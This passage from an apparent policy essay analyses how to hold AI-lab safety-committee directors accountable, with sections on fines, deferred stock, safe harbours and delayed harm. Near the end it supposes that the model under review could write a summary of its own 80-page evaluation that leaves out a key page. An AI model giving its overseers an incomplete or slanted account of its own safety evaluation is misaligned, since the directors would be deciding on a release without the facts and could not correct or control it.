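- whichever sanction the law uses, there is a 10 percent chance that she receives it.

It also assumes that other people pay the whole judgment in 99 cases out of 100, and that she loses all $10 million in the remaining case. The pay figures come from Anthropic's policy, and every other number is invented.

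| Sanction | Amount at stake | Assumed chance | Share nobody reimburses | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million insured judgment | $10 million | 10% | 1% | $10,000 |
| Fine of one year's pay | $425,000 | 10% | 100% | $42,500 |
| Three years' deferred stock awards | $975,000 | 10% | 100% | $97,500 |
| Five-year bar | $2,125,000 | 10% | 100% | $212,500 |

The $100 million judgment is by far the largest sanction, but it has the lowest expected cost to the director. Doubling it would not raise that cost, because she has only $10 million to lose.

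The ranking depends mostly on the share of each penalty that the director must pay herself. If her share of the judgment rose from 1 percent to 4.25 percent, its expected cost to her would equal that of the fine, and at 21.25 percent it would equal that of the bar. If she could insure 99 percent of the fine, its expected cost would fall to $425 plus the premium.

The strength of the deterrent also depends on the chance of enforcement. The table uses 10 percent for both the regulator and the shareholders, which is high for both. If the regulator's chance were below about 2.4 percent, the fine would have a lower expected cost to the director than the insured judgment. A lawmaker who bans insurance but gives the regulator no staff could therefore end up with a weaker deterrent than the current one.

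The bar's place at the bottom of the table depends on how long she had planned to stay. The bar would cost her $850,000 in lost pay, less than the forfeiture, if she had planned to leave in two years, and almost nothing if she had planned to leave next month. Many directors are near the end of their careers. Spencer Stuart's *2026 S&P 500 New Director Snapshot* (2026) puts the average age of sitting independent directors at 63.8, and 54 percent of newly appointed directors had already retired from their main careers. A younger director with a second board seat at average pay would lose about $3.8 million.

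Liability gives a member a reason to be careful only if care lowers her chance of punishment. If a regulator fines 10 percent of careless members after a disaster and 8 percent of careful ones, being careful saves her an expected $8,500. If it fines only 1 percent of careful members, being careful saves her $38,250. A five-year bar would cost her five times as much as the fine, but if the regulator imposed it on 10 percent of careless members and 8 percent of careful ones, being careful would save her $42,500, only slightly more than in the second case. Listed duties therefore have another advantage, because a regulator can check them without being influenced by how bad the disaster was.

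But her stock awards also discourage her from stopping a release. Stock makes up about 76 percent of the annual package at Anthropic. If stopping a release cut the share price by 10 percent, she would lose $97,500 for doing her job, on awards the company was still holding. That is exactly the expected cost of forfeiting them. The company could prevent this loss by fixing the held-back amount in dollars when it makes each award.

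Forfeiture of a fixed amount looks like the best of the four options for most members. It costs the member more than a year's pay, nobody has to collect it from her, and its effect does not depend on whether she wants another board seat. A capped fine would be a reasonable substitute where pay is low.

### Harm that is too large, too late or hard to trace

No sanction on a director could cover the cost of a catastrophe. Nuclear power has the same problem on a larger scale. Kierans and colleagues describe how the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available. Victims should get some money quickly, but the cap does not limit the damage. Money for the victims of an AI disaster would likewise have to come from companies, insurers or the government, and the only use of a committee member's liability would be to make her more careful.

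Even for that purpose, fining members only after a disaster works badly. Suppose one careless approval in a thousand leads to a catastrophe, and the regulator always fines the member $425,000 when it does. The expected cost of carelessness is $425. If inspectors instead check the committee's records every year and catch one unread evaluation in five, the same fine gives an expected cost of $85,000, which is 200 times as much. The regulator can also collect the fine, which it might not be able to do after a catastrophe.

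Punishing members for not reading an evaluation also avoids most arguments about causation. After a disaster, each of three members could say that the other two would have approved the release anyway, or that a rival's model caused the harm. Neither defense matters if the breach is the failure to read the document. The committee would have to record each member's vote and reasons separately, since joint minutes make it easy for members to avoid individual responsibility.

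Delay is a problem even for a rule about conduct. Thieves might steal a model in 2028 and use it in an attack in 2032, two years after a committee member left the board. Investigators might discover only then that she had known about the weak security. She can still be fined, but she may have spent or given away the money. Deferred pay solves this if the company holds it for a set period after each release, perhaps five years, whether or not she is still a director.

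Spencer Stuart found that 67 percent of large listed companies already offer directors a deferred pay plan. These plans are usually optional, and Vnuk and colleagues report that only a minority of companies make directors wait until they leave the board to receive their shares. An AI developer would have to make deferral compulsory. It should also put the money in a separate account that its creditors can't reach. Otherwise, a disaster that bankrupted the company would wipe out members' deferred pay whether or not they had been careful.

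### When refusal should be the safer choice

If a member can lose money for approving a dangerous model but never for blocking a safe one, she has a financial reason to refuse approval. Whether that is good depends on how much harm a dangerous model could do and how much would be lost by blocking a safe one.

Suppose a release would bring the public $2 billion in benefits but has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million, so the public is better off with the release. If the chance were one in 100, the expected damage would be $10 billion and the committee ought to refuse. A member who faces a penalty only for approving has reason to refuse in both cases, because she receives none of the $2 billion.

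It makes sense for a committee to lean towards refusal when a mistake would be irreversible and waiting does little harm. For example, a developer may want to release its most capable model yet when it could run another month of tests first. Leaning towards refusal makes much less sense when delay is dangerous. Blocking an update that repairs a weak safeguard leaves people using the unrepaired model, and refusing to approve a tool that finds security flaws may leave hospitals open to attack.

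A rule could separate these cases by reserving the heavier sanctions for the most serious dangers. It could use the thresholds in Anthropic's draft bill, $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured, although the draft uses them for a different purpose. For other releases, the member would have to read the evaluation and record her reasons whichever way she voted, so the rule would not favour approval or refusal.

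Members also face strong pressure to approve a release. They hold stock, they depend on managers who have worked on the model for months, and they know a competitor may release first. A moderate legal bias towards refusal could offset some of this pressure.

Directors who oppose a popular chief executive can also lose their seats. Fan and Nguyen recount how OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly 670 of the 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within five days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who remained after his dismissal had lost their seats. The board was not vetoing a particular model, but a committee member considering a veto would surely remember what happened.

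### Experts and defensive paperwork

Few people know enough to question an AI lab's safety staff, and many of them already work for a lab. A liability rule that deterred a tenth of qualified candidates could do more harm than the carelessness it prevented. Research on director recruitment suggests that even the risk of a lawsuit covered by insurance deters some good people.

The risk of an unlimited judgment would probably deter a university researcher more than a retired chief executive, because the researcher has less money to spend on lawyers and less experience of being sued. If the sanction is capped, both know the worst case before they join the committee. Kierans and colleagues think a cap on liability can encourage nuclear power companies to accept demanding safety rules. A committee member might similarly accept inspection of her work in return for a firm limit on what she could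 lose.

Paperwork is harder to prevent, because listed duties create it by design. Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that, before the 2011 Fukushima accident, the Japanese nuclear industry's formal compliance procedures coexisted with "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'". A committee could likewise file every evaluation without discussing any of them. Kierans and colleagues recommend requiring companies to record the trade-offs they make between risks and their reasons for them. This is more useful than a record that a discussion took place, because a later reader can judge the reasoning.

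The list also has to be short enough for part-time directors to follow. At the hundred largest American companies, the typical audit committee meets nine times a year, according to Vnuk and colleagues. A developer that updates its models every few weeks could need far more meetings, but boards that meet more than twice as often as usual pay only about 3 percent more. If members don't have time to do the work, they will sign for evaluations they haven't read. Developers should either pay for the extra time or require a full review only for releases that add significant new capabilities.

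### Safe harbours for members who object or investigate

A safe harbour protects anyone who meets its conditions. The simplest one for a safety committee would protect a member who votes against a release and records her reasons. She could not lose pay over that release, and shareholders could not sue her for the lost profit. Delaware's business judgment rule already gives her most of that protection against lawsuits, so the safe harbour's main legal benefit would be certainty.

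Members could abuse a rule that protects them from liability for releases they objected to. On a committee that decides by majority, a member who expects to be outvoted can object to every release without consequence and be immune when one goes wrong. Requiring unanimous approval would stop this, because every objection would then block a release and the member would have to defend the objection. But it would also give one stubborn member a great deal of power. A compromise is to protect members only if their objection names a specific danger and goes to the outside evaluators, who must answer it before the release.

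Legal immunity would not stop a company from removing a committee member who used her veto. At Anthropic, according to The Standard, an independent trust elects a majority of the directors, and the founders' special shares carry great weight in electing the rest. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Any protection for a veto should therefore restrict removal as well. For example, a company that drops a member within two years of her objection could be required to tell the regulator why and pay out the rest of her term.

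A second safe harbour could build on Delaware's protection for directors who rely in good faith on other people's reports. It could cover members of an AI safety committee only if they had direct access to the people who ran the tests, without managers in the room. Anthropic's draft bill would protect whistleblowers, which would make such conversations safer for staff. Members would lose the protection if they voted for the release after managers refused access, or if they had reason to think that a report was misleading.

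Evaluators should send their findings straight to every committee member. Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluators would report imminent dangers to the Commerce Department. If the committee received the same report on the same day, managers could not soften it, and no member could later claim she hadn't been told.

The safe harbour should not cover reliance on a summary written by an AI model. Mondaq's *Board Oversight In The Age Of AI* explains that Delaware's protection assumes a human source, so directors must rely on the people who use and check an AI system's output. A busy committee member will be tempted to have a model condense the 80-page evaluation, and the most convenient model may be the one under review or a closely related one. If the summary left out page 63, the member should be protected only if a named person had compared it with the full report.
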